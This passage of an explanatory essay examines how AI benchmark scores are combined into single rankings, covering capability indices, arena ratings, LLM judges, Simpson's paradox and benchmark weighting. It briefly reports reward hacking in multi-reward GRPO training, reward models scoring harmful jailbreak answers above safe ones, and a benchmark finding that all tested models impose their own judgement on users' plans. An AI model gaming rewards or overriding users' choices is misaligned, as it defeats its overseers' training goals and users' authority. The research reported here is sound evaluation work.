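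Epoch AI says the index gives more weight to the benchmarks that "carry the most signal". This is sensible for measuring general capability, since a test that every model passes doesn't help to compare them. But the slope also depends on how well a benchmark agrees with the others. If scores on a test hardly rise with estimated capability, the best-fitting curve is nearly flat and the test gets little weight. This could easily happen to a test of harmlessness. Its results would then barely affect the index, even though a buyer could not have guessed them from the other scores.

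If two models have taken the same benchmarks and one is a Pareto improvement on the other, it always gets the higher estimate, as long as the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes stay fixed. This isn't guaranteed for models that took different benchmarks, because the choice of tests can raise or lower a model's estimate. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

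The choice of benchmarks also affects the weights. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says its collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and suggests that users with other priorities choose their own benchmarks or add explicit weights. Because the method estimates everything together, new results can slightly change the score of a model that nobody has retested.

### How many dimensions do benchmark scores have?

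A single number is a good summary of benchmark results only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. Epoch AI tested this on 17 benchmarks with rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch's description of its analysis gives the last two figures the other way round.)

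The fitted curves in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* give a similar result. The single capability number explains on average 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch's results on one test cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any two benchmarks would rank those models in much the same order. The rankings may differ far more for models released within a few months of each other, which are usually the ones a buyer has to choose between.

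Principal component analysis can find more than one pattern in benchmark scores. It forms weighted sums of the scores, with the squares of each sum's weights adding up to 1. The first component is the sum that varies most across models. The second is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Factor analysis, a related method, treats the scores as the result of a few hidden abilities, plus noise specific to each test.

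Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight results. The first component captures about half of the variance. Its largest weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond down to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, so it looks like general capability. The second component has weights of both signs:

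| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
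| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five with the lowest all came from OpenAI. Two models with the same general capability but opposite values on this component would get similar scores on the index, even though one would be better at operating a computer and the other at interpreting video.

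The evidence for a second component is weak. When Epoch compared the components with those in random data of the same shape, the second was only borderline significant and the rest looked like noise. But many scores were missing, and Epoch filled each gap using the five most similar models, which probably makes the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

Epoch offers two explanations for the dominant first component. A single underlying ability could improve performance on everything, or developers could be working on many separate skills at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look similar either way. Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for separate skills, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. If that is right, "general capability" partly reflects which skills developers chose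 to improve, and a developer with different priorities could break the pattern.

A 2026 extension of the index gives every model four abilities and gives every benchmark a positive weight on each. The abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. One reason for the extension was to include people on the same scales. Most people find the abstract puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single index can produce both orders of difficulty.

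The four-axis version predicts held-out scores much better than a one-dimensional version, but this doesn't establish that there are four abilities. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. Some of the improvement may also come from differences between people and AI models, which matter less to someone who only wants to compare models.

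### Correlation does not measure importance

Suppose six models have these scores for coding and legal research: (20, 25), (40, 38), (60, 62), (80, 90), (85, 85) and (90, 80). The correlation between the two skills is 0.97, so one number summarises the whole set very well. Among the three best models, however, the correlation is −1. A law firm should choose the fourth model and a software company the sixth. Their choice depends on how many points of one skill they would give up for a point of the other, which the correlation does not measure.

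High correlation among the component scores makes the choice of weights matter less for the overall ranking, as it did for the Human Development Index. The weights therefore don't need much attention when tracking progress over several years, but they still do when choosing among current models. The index also leaves out speed and price, which may decide that choice.

Equal steps on the index don't have to be equally valuable either. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. But when Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the relationship holds, a gain of 10 points quadruples the horizon, which could mean going from 1 hour to 4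 or from 10 hours to 40. A company whose typical job takes 30 hours would benefit little from the first increase and a great deal from the second.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the logistic curve determines the size of the intervals, so even the claim that equal steps represent equal gains in capability depends on that curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does going from 88% to 95%. An S-curve based on the normal distribution would make the first gain about a quarter larger than the second. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

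The same essay describes the choice of curve as a fairly minor problem for the broad trend, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order. It raises a larger concern about benchmark design. People design new benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so a change in how they do this could look like a change in the speed of AI progress.

### Ratings from overall preferences

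Preference ratings avoid the choice of benchmarks altogether. On LMArena, a public website, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, describe how the site turns these votes into a ranking. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a rating θ and assumes that the probability of a beating b is

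P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_a − θ_b)))

This is the same logistic function, with an opponent in place of a benchmark. A computer finds the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. LMArena weights each vote by 1 divided by the chance of showing that pair of models, so that frequently shown pairs don't dominate the fit.

In the Bradley–Terry model, only differences between ratings matter, and they convert directly into odds. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 in both cases, so the model predicts that A beats C with odds of 49 to 9, or 84% of the time. It makes this prediction whatever the voters think, and it still produces a ranking if their votes form a cycle.

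The main advantage of such ratings is that nobody has to agree on a list of objectives first. Voters can respond to tone, clarity or tact, for which there may be no good benchmark, and can weigh these qualities differently for a condolence letter than for a database query. All eight computer science researchers interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) preferred arena rankings to fixed-benchmark leaderboards. The study was small, however, and seven of them also wanted to see costs, which a vote between two answers doesn't reflect.

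The disadvantage is that the vote records only the outcome of the trade-off. If a user prefers a friendly answer with a mistake to a curt, correct one, the data don't show whether she valued friendliness more or failed to notice the mistake.

### Hidden differences among raters

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when raters choose for different reasons that the data don't record. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a choice but is missing from the data, such as the rater's income or the objective the rater had in mind.

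They proved that a Bradley–Terry fit then ranks the options by Borda count, here an option's average probability of beating the others. Their proof assumes unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons of all pairs. The core of the argument is short. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number:

Σ_b P(a beats b) = Σ_b σ(θ_a − θ_b)

If each sum includes a comparison of the option with itself, counted as half a win, the right-hand side is the same increasing function of θ for every option, so a higher average win rate always means a higher rating. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a regularisation term so that a best fit always exists, but this doesn't change the order. The result also applies to LMArena's method, given enough votes, because its weighting has the same effect as showing all pairs equally often.

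The models A, B and C from earlier show how this affects objectives. Suppose a share q of raters judge only by helpfulness and the rest only by harmlessness. A wins every comparison on helpfulness and none on harmlessness, so its average win rate is q. Similarly, C's is 1 − q, and B's is always one half. The share q therefore acts as the weight on helpfulness. A ranks first when q is above one half and C when it is below, while B, the compromise, can at best tie for first.

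As with any Borda count, adding a model can also change the order of the others. With q = 0.55, the order is A, B, C, but adding model E from earlier moves C from last place to first, because every rater prefers C to E.

Comparisons also omit how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Low-income students benefit greatly from hearing about Pell Grants, a form of aid, but most of the chatbot's users have high incomes and would rather read about something else. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from the information and 20% gain 20 units. Including it gives an average gain of 3.2 units per user, but 80% of users prefer answers without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

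More comparisons of the same kind would not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average benefits from such data, even with unlimited comparisons. The rating does recover that order when hidden differences act like independent random noise with the same distribution for every option (subject to a mild technical condition). This may be roughly true when raters want the same thing and only make mistakes, but it isn't in the Pell Grant case, where the disagreement is about one topic and is correlated with income.

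Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested for the problem in a public dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. Raters had judged about half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety training.

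| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Training the reward model on both halves produces a compromise that no one explicitly chose. The model keeps most of the accuracy on helpfulness but scores the harmful answer higher in a quarter of cases.

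Their remedy is to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer rather than a single score. An answer that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range because the two groups of ratings disagree about it. Judging answers by the bottom 1% of the range reduced the preference for harmful answers to 13.4% in the better of two versions, with 66.2% agreement on helpfulness. The trade-off remains, but choosing the bottom 1% amounts to a rule limiting how much helpfulness can make up for harm, which developers can state and change.

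### The criteria that judge models favour

Collecting human votes is slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use an AI model as the judge. Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular example, has 500 questions. The judge uses a five-point scale to compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the verdicts into scores.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked judges to rate answers on five criteria as well as overall, without saying how much each criterion should count. They then calculated how closely the scores on each criterion followed the overall scores, averaging the results over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic:

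| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These correlations don't show how much weight the judges gave each criterion. Most of the models had nearly identical safety scores, so safety could not have affected the ranking much even if the judges cared about it a great deal. The figure for style is also hard to interpret, because a judge that likes an answer for other reasons may also give it a high mark for style.

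A second experiment deals with this better because Feuer and colleagues altered the answers themselves. They changed the best-scoring model's answers in one respect at a time and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Changing an important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Making the answers as short as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

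The changes differ in size, since sarcasm affects a whole answer and a false statement may take up only one sentence. But most users would presumably prefer a rude, correct answer to a polite one that is wrong about something important. For them, this judge gave tone too much weight relative to correctness. It may also have missed many of the errors, in which case a stronger judge would penalise them more.

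Stating the criteria doesn't ensure that a judge's verdicts follow from them. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tried to predict each overall verdict on Arena-Hard-Auto from the same judge's scores on the five criteria. They used both a weighted sum and a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores. The share of variance that neither formula could explain was

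- 26.2% for GPT-4o-mini
- 44.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo
- 51.9% for QwQ-32B when it reasoned before answering, and about 60% when it didn't
- 70.8% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning, and 87.4% to 90.5% without

Some of this may not be noise, because the instructions told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered in the question's field. A judge that gave correctness more weight in mathematics than in creative writing would be following the instructions, but no single formula would fit its verdicts. Even so, a reader could not work out a judge's weights from its scores. In one set of comparisons, most pairs of criteria also had correlations above 0.93, so the judges barely distinguished between, say, completeness and correctness.

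After the conversion to Bradley–Terry ratings, a weighted sum of the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the uncertainty in the verdicts. Part of the improvement in fit is probably real, because combining hundreds of verdicts would reduce random noise. But combining them can't remove a preference that affects every verdict in the same direction, such as a dislike of short answers.

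Judges have improved since these experiments. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models and considered them broadly trustworthy in aggregate. On 600 question-answer pairs, changes to the test design rarely affected how accurately the judges classified answers as right or wrong, but they did affect how lenient the judges were. More detailed instructions lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching to another judge model changed it by up to 56.1 points. Questions with a right answer are an easier test than open-ended ones, where the judge also has to decide what matters.

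### Users whom one rating leaves out

Haghtalab and colleagues show that a single rating can fail a large group of users even when every vote is honest and carefully considered. In their example, 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The majority's preferred model gets 60% of the votes in every pair, so the Bradley–Terry ranking matches the majority's order. A majority user who tries the top three models will be happy, but a minority user gets her three least favourite models, and her favourite is ranked last.

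They also construct a second population, with ten different rankings, that produces the same 60–40 split in every pair. In it, each user's favourite is a, b or c, so the same top three suits everyone. No method that uses only the total votes for each pair can distinguish the two populations, so a leaderboard also needs a record of which votes came from the same person.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a condition called local stability. If a model is outside the top k on a leaderboard, no more than 1/k of users should prefer it to every model in the top k. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three models, a, b and c, which exceeds the limit of one third. Moving f to second place solves the problem, because every user's favourite is then in the top two.

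Their algorithm looks for users whom the models chosen so far don't serve well and adds models that those users like. It asks each user for several comparisons and chooses the pairs based on earlier answers, so it can't use the votes LMArena has already collected.

To test it, they simulated users from LMArena data on 20 leading models. They treated the Bradley–Terry ranking within each of 20 categories of prompts as typical of one group, then added random variation. With little variation inside the groups, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and the top five. With moderate variation it did so only for the top five, and with a lot of variation it never did. The new rankings satisfied local stability in every case.

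The simulation shows that realistic differences between kinds of prompts are enough to cause the problem, but it doesn't measure how many actual users are affected. The formal guarantee is also much weaker than the simulated results. For the version with a proven bound on full rankings, the bound allows the share of dissatisfied users to reach about 64 times the 1/k limit, so it rules out nothing for the first 64 places.

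A pluralistic ranking also changes what a high position means. In the example, f would be in second place although it loses to every other model by 60% to 40%. Such a ranking is useful to someone who plans to try several models and keep the best. An organisation that has to pick one model for all its staff would do better with a, or with separate results for the two groups to see which group the choice would disappoint.

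## What one combined score hides

An organisation can agree with every weight behind a combined score and still choose the wrong model. Two models with the same total may be good at different things, and how models rank may depend on which benchmarks are in the index or which tasks each model received. Once developers train for a combined score, the total can rise while something users care about gets worse.

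### Different strengths behind similar totals

Much of this information is lost within each benchmark's score, before anyone combines benchmarks. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) presents BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks in ten languages. A small language model labels each question by subject, required skill and whether it concerns a particular culture. In a validation test, 87% of its subject labels were correct. Evaluators can use these labels to break down a model's total score by category.

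BenchHub's developers tested 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 32,954 English questions. They found that 29.5% of pairs of models changed order between science and art and sports. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, so 31 of them changed order. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs, so the two subjects have something in common, but not much. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is

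τ = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs in a different order)

if there are no ties. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and 0.41 here.

The developers also compared pairs of models whose total accuracy differed by at most five percentage points. The median difference in total accuracy was 1.24 points. For each pair, they then averaged the absolute difference in accuracy over the subjects. This average gap had a median of 4.70 points and a maximum of 8.46. If one model leads by five points on half the subjects and trails by five on the other half, the average gap is five points but the totals are equal. Chance explains only a little of the gap, since sampling noise would produce an average of less than one point if the questions were spread evenly over the six subjects.

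When models have different strengths, the mix of questions affects the result. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MMLU but only 25.5% of the prompts from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). In the Korean version of MMLU, 76.1% of the questions are about STEM subjects. A model that does worse on the Korean version than on the English one may be weak in Korean or just in science.

BenchHub also presents a test for a legal chatbot, with questions that require legal knowledge, reasoning and free-form answers. Qwen3-30B came first on this test, while the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B came first on a general one. But each came second on the test the other won, so a law firm that chose its model by the general ranking would probably have lost little.

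### Which benchmarks are in the index

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models on how they treat their users, using 809 criteria drawn from 26 benchmarks. A model passes the 460 positive criteria by doing something helpful, such as encouraging healthy coping, and the 349 negative ones by avoiding something harmful, such as encouraging teenagers to keep secrets from their parents. For each criterion, one AI model played the user in six conversations and another judged the results.

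The benchmarks vary greatly in size. KORA and the Stanford Taxonomy together supply 183 of the 349 negative criteria. If every conversation counts equally, these two benchmarks have 52% of the weight. If every benchmark counts equally, they have 8%. The five best models had these pass rates on the negative criteria:

| Model | Equal weight per conversation | Equal weight per benchmark |
|---|---|---|
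| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | 55.9% |

On the negative criteria, changing the weighting moves Luna from second place to fourth and Claude Sonnet 5 from fourth to second. Weighting every criterion equally favours benchmarks with long lists of criteria, while weighting every benchmark equally gives a benchmark with one negative criterion as much weight as one with 109. On the positive criteria, all ten models keep their order under both weightings.

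Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also recalculated the results with one benchmark left out at a time. On the positive criteria, Terra led Luna by only 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.3 to 1.7, so the full results didn't show which model was better on those criteria. Leaving out either KORA or the Stanford Taxonomy reversed their order. On the negative criteria, Terra led by 2.1 points and stayed ahead whichever benchmark was left out.

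Some of the differences between benchmarks are much larger. GLM-5.2 came ninth on the positive criteria overall but first on a benchmark of support for creative work, where it passed 87 of 96 conversations. On the positive criteria for financial advice, the models ranked in roughly the reverse of their overall order (rank correlation −0.57). But results for single benchmarks are noisier. Terra passed 29 of the 54 financial conversations and GLM-5.2 passed 34, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

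### Unequal mixes of tasks

A total can even favour a model that is worse at every kind of task. Suppose two models, X and Y, each attempt 100 tasks:

| | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 of 10 (90%) | 30 of 90 (33%) | 39% |
| Y | 72 of 90 (80%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 75% |

X has the higher success rate on both kinds of task, but its overall rate is 36 points lower because it attempted mostly hard tasks. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

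The remedy is to apply the same mix of tasks to both models. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, recommends direct standardisation, a weighted sum of a model's success rates by category, with the same weights for every model. If easy and hard tasks each count for half, X scores 61.7% and Y scores 55%. X stays ahead whatever the weights, since it leads in both categories. The method works only if every model has results in every category that is given weight. If Y had attempted no hard tasks, we could only guess its score on an even mix.

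A fixed test set prevents Simpson's paradox if every model gets every question and unanswered questions count as failures. All models then face the same mix of categories, so a model that beats another in every category must also have the higher total. The paradox can occur when the tasks differ between models, as can happen with records of real use, where people choose which model gets which job, and with leaderboards that leave out questions on which a model crashed or ran out of time.

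Pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, give a real example. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, studied 33,596 pull requests from five AI coding agents. Project maintainers accepted 53.8% of those that credited a co-author, usually a human, and 79.8% of those that didn't. It looks as though human help made the work worse. Within four of the five agents, however, the pull requests with a co-author did better:

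| Agent | Share with a co-author | Accepted with a co-author | Accepted without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Copilot | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Cursor | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% |
| Devin | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% |
| Claude Code | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% |

Codex produced 65% of all the pull requests and almost never credited a co-author, so most pull requests without a credited co-author came from Codex. It also had a high acceptance rate.

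The split by agent was also misleading. When Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same project, Devin's gap shrank from 33.5 points to 1.6. Most of Copilot's pull requests without a co-author were unfinished drafts, and once they excluded those with only one commit, its gap within projects fell from 36.2 points to a statistically insignificant 4.8. That comparison included only 38 pull requests without a co-author, so it can't rule out a moderate benefit. Splitting a total by one variable can still leave an unfair comparison, because the pull requests in each category can differ in other ways.

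Comparisons between agents have the same problem. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests from the same data. Claude Code had the highest acceptance rates for documentation (92.3%) and new features (72.6%), but its overall rate was 71.9%, against 77.9% for Codex. This is partly because new features made up more than half of its work, and maintainers accept them less often than documentation. It isn't a full Simpson's reversal, because Codex did better at fixing bugs and some other tasks. The evidence is also thin, since Claude Code had only 139 pull requests, and its 92.3% for documentation means about 12 out of 13.

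Even on a fixed test set, an average can hide harm to particular groups. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a model to be less biased about one characteristic makes it more biased about others. The pooled scores showed no such effect, but when the researchers separated the results by context, they found that bias in ambiguous cases had become significantly worse for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. They relate this to Simpson's paradox, but if the model answered the same questions before and after training, a simpler explanation is that gains in some contexts cancelled out losses in others.

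### Training for the total

So far we have treated the models as fixed. But if a combined score also influences which models people buy, developers have a reason to raise it with as little effort as possible. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a model from economics, in which a benchmark designer sets the weights and a developer chooses how much effort to put into each test.

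In a simple version, effort aᵢ raises the score on test i by aᵢ points and costs cᵢaᵢ²/2, so each further point costs more than the last. If the test has weight vᵢ, the developer chooses aᵢ to maximise

vᵢaᵢ − cᵢaᵢ²/2

The best choice is aᵢ = vᵢ/cᵢ. With equal weights, a test that is four times easier to improve on gets four times as much effort.

This isn't necessarily a distortion, because society also gains from cheap improvements. If a point on test i is worth wᵢ to society, the ideal effort is wᵢ/cᵢ, and the designer can bring it about by setting vᵢ = wᵢ. The harm comes from weights that don't match the value of the tests. Haupt and colleagues also consider a developer who dislikes risk. The best weight in that case is

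vᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + r sᵢcᵢ)

where r is the developer's aversion to risk and sᵢ is the variance of the test's random noise. Noisy tests should count for less because they make effort a gamble.

Haupt and colleagues used a family of language models with 4 billion parameters to estimate the cheapest way to improve on each question in a widely used set of tests. The cheapest way was fine-tuning on example answers for 50.3% of the questions, reinforcement learning for 35.4%, and more pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) for 14.3%. The questions that needed pretraining cost a median of 29 times as much to improve on as those that needed fine-tuning.

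Haupt and colleagues conclude that equal weights would steer developers towards whatever fine-tuning can fix, and that better weights would reduce this distortion. But their formula gives expensive questions less weight than cheap ones of equal value, so it would correct the imbalance only if the neglected questions were more valuable. The study took its costs from public prices and small models, and didn't observe what any developer did.

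Training directly on a sum of rewards has been found to go wrong in a way that resembles the example of the university dean, where publications dominated the total because professors differed most in them. *MO-GRPO* (2025) examines GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning that compares several replies to the same prompt. As *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) sets out, it judges each reply by

(reward of the reply − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

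Suppose the reward is the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score, which are uncorrelated. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and readability has one of 1, the sum correlates at 0.995 with readability and only 0.10 with accuracy. The model learns to write readable replies and almost ignores accuracy, even though both scores have equal weight in the sum. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as one variant does, doesn't help, because this changes the size of the total but not the relative contribution of each score.

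*MO-GRPO* instead divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, which in this example gives both rewards a correlation of 0.71 with the combined score. In experiments with simple choice problems, translation from English into Japanese and Chinese, and instruction following, the method consistently avoided reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards for behaviour its developers didn't want. Giving the rewards equal influence is still a choice of weights, and it is the wrong choice if accuracy matters more.

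A combined score can also rise without any attempt to game it. In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) scored AI agents on 800 financial tasks using nine metrics, including correct tool choice, how few steps the agent took and the quality of its final answer. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate good examples. Its score for choosing tools rose from 0.33 to 0.60, and its ratings for the relevance and logic of its steps each rose by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. But the share of tasks it left unanswered rose from 32.1% to 43.9%, and the rating of its final answers fell from 2.00 to 1.93.

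The first three changes add 0.057 to the mean of the nine metrics, and the drop in answer quality subtracts less than 0.002. A developer who watched only the mean would probably have seen good progress. A second round of training used pairs of better and worse attempts, chosen with the nine-metric evaluation. It raised the answer rating to 2.71 and cut unfinished tasks to 5.8%, but the same training made a smaller model's answers slightly worse.

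### Do several objectives prevent over-optimisation?

Measuring several objectives could make it harder to over-optimise any one of them. Sparrow supports this, since training it on human preference alone made it break its rules more often. There is also a statistical reason. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a measure as

M = G + ξ

where G is the real goal and ξ is an error. Someone who picks the model with the highest M gets partly a good model and partly a lucky error. If G and ξ are normally distributed with equal variances, on average half of a model's lead in M is real. With the average of four measures of the same goal, whose errors are independent, four fifths of it is real.

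This protection weakens when the measures share an error. If one AI judge that favours long answers scores all four measures, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, only 62% of the lead is real. The same paper finds that the problem is weak when the errors are normally distributed, but that when extreme errors are more common, it can be strong enough that further optimisation does harm.

The argument also depends on the objectives measuring the same thing. Helpfulness and harmlessness don't, so their sum can rise when training improves one and worsens the other. Sorensen and colleagues want benchmarks to report a separate score for every objective, which would show the loss.

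### What makes a ranking robust

Some rankings barely change when the scores are combined differently. Cao and colleagues ranked 13 models by the mean of their nine metrics, with Claude Opus 4.6 first at 0.788 and Qwen-3.5-9B last at 0.412. They then tried leaving out one metric at a time, giving equal weight to four groups of metrics, and using the median. Kendall's tau with the original ranking was at least 0.974 every time, which means at most one of the 78 pairs of models changed order. For example, leaving out the metric for taking few steps put Qwen3.5-397B ahead of KiMi-2.5, which had led by 0.004. Using a different AI judge changed the order of only two pairs.

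In the published scores, one model is a Pareto improvement on the other in 25 of the 78 pairs, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. No rule that increases with every metric can reverse the order of these pairs, which is partly why the ranking is so stable. The number rises to 56 without the two efficiency metrics, which reward agents for taking few steps and not repeating tool calls. The models also differ greatly in strength, so a modest change in weights can't close most of the remaining gaps.

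The three alternative rules all keep most of the metrics and let a model's strengths make up for its weaknesses. Less similar rules change the ranking more. Ranking by final-answer correctness alone puts GPT-5.4 first instead of third and moves OSS-120B from 11th to sixth. Ranking by each model's lowest score also puts GPT-5.4 first. The stability that Cao and colleagues found holds across the three similar rules, but it doesn't extend to a buyer who cares mainly about correct answers.

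Huang proposes measuring how robust a lead is to reweighting by finding the smallest shift in weight between categories that would erase it. Suppose an agent leads by ten points in a category that makes up 60% of the tasks and trails by five in the category that makes up the other 40%, for an overall lead of four points. The lead disappears if the first category's weight falls to one third, a shift of about 27 percentage points. If the agent leads in every category, no reweighting can erase its lead.

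A lead must also be larger than the noise. Huang compared all 45 pairs among the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. In 39 pairs, the lead was either smaller than two points or not statistically distinguishable from zero. In one more, the lead depended on the mix of tasks, leaving five stable pairs. After a correction for making 45 comparisons at once, none was statistically significant. Two agents in Huang's example scored 79.2% and 78.8%, a difference of two tasks.

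*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this kind of uncertainty by resampling the tasks many times and recording how often each model gets each rank. It also studies the winner's curse, the tendency of the top score to be too high because the winner was probably lucky. If ten agents all had a true success rate of 78% on 500 tasks and their errors were independent, the highest score would average almost 81%. The effect is smaller when agents tend to fail on the same tasks.

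### Stable rankings and unacceptable weaknesses

A ranking can pass all these tests and still put an inadequate model first. Claude Opus 4.6 led the *FinTrace* ranking under all three alternative rules, but it scored only 2.65 out of 5 for the factual correctness of its final answers. Its total of 0.788 looks much better because it includes high marks for choosing tools and avoiding repetition. A bank that needs correct figures might reasonably reject all 13 models.

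A combined score can make a weak model look better than it is. Qwen-3.5-9B, at the bottom of the ranking, got perfect marks on both efficiency metrics and the lowest marks of any model on the other seven. Cao and colleagues explain that weak models look efficient because they call very few tools, or the wrong ones. The two perfect marks contribute 0.222 of its total of 0.412. The published totals imply that Cao and colleagues divide the five-point ratings by five, so the worst possible rating still earns 0.2. An agent that chose no correct tools and got the worst rating on everything else could therefore score 0.356 if its efficiency marks were perfect.

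Weaknesses that all models share equally don't affect a ranking. One of ImpactBench's benchmarks tests whether a model imposes its own judgement on a user's plans, and all ten models failed every negative criterion. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that the criteria or the judge may partly explain this result. If the result is correct, every model a buyer could choose from the ranking has this fault.

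ImpactBench's public website shows letter grades for separate kinds of behaviour next to the overall grade. GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B− overall and an F for promoting learning and skill development. A school looking for an AI tutor would need to know about the F, but would have no reason to suspect it from the B− alone.

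## How broad each objective should be

A school can see that GPT-5.6 Luna got an F for promoting learning only because ImpactBench grades that kind of behaviour separately. Someone has to decide how much each objective covers before anyone sets weights, and that decision already merges some results and keeps others apart.

### An objective is already a combined score

A test of "safety" contains requests of many kinds. If o₁, …, oₖ are a model's scores on each kind, its score on the whole test is

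o = s₁o₁ + … + sₖoₖ

where each s is the share of requests that belong to that kind. This is a weighted sum, and its weights depend on how many requests of each kind the test's authors collected. An evaluator who later gives safety a weight of 0.4 is giving each kind 0.4 times its share.

Suppose we test two models, F and G, on a set of requests. Half are dangerous, and a model should refuse them. The other half sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, and a model should answer them.

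| Model | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests answered | "Safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| G | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Models F and G both score 80 on a single safety objective, so any commensurating function that receives only this score gives them the same result, whatever weights it uses. But a company that runs a chatbot for teenagers might want F, while a hospital pharmacy whose staff routinely ask about lethal doses might want G.

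The tie also depends on the test's mix of requests. With three dangerous requests for every harmless one, F scores 87.5, and with the opposite mix it scores 72.5. G scores 80 either way.

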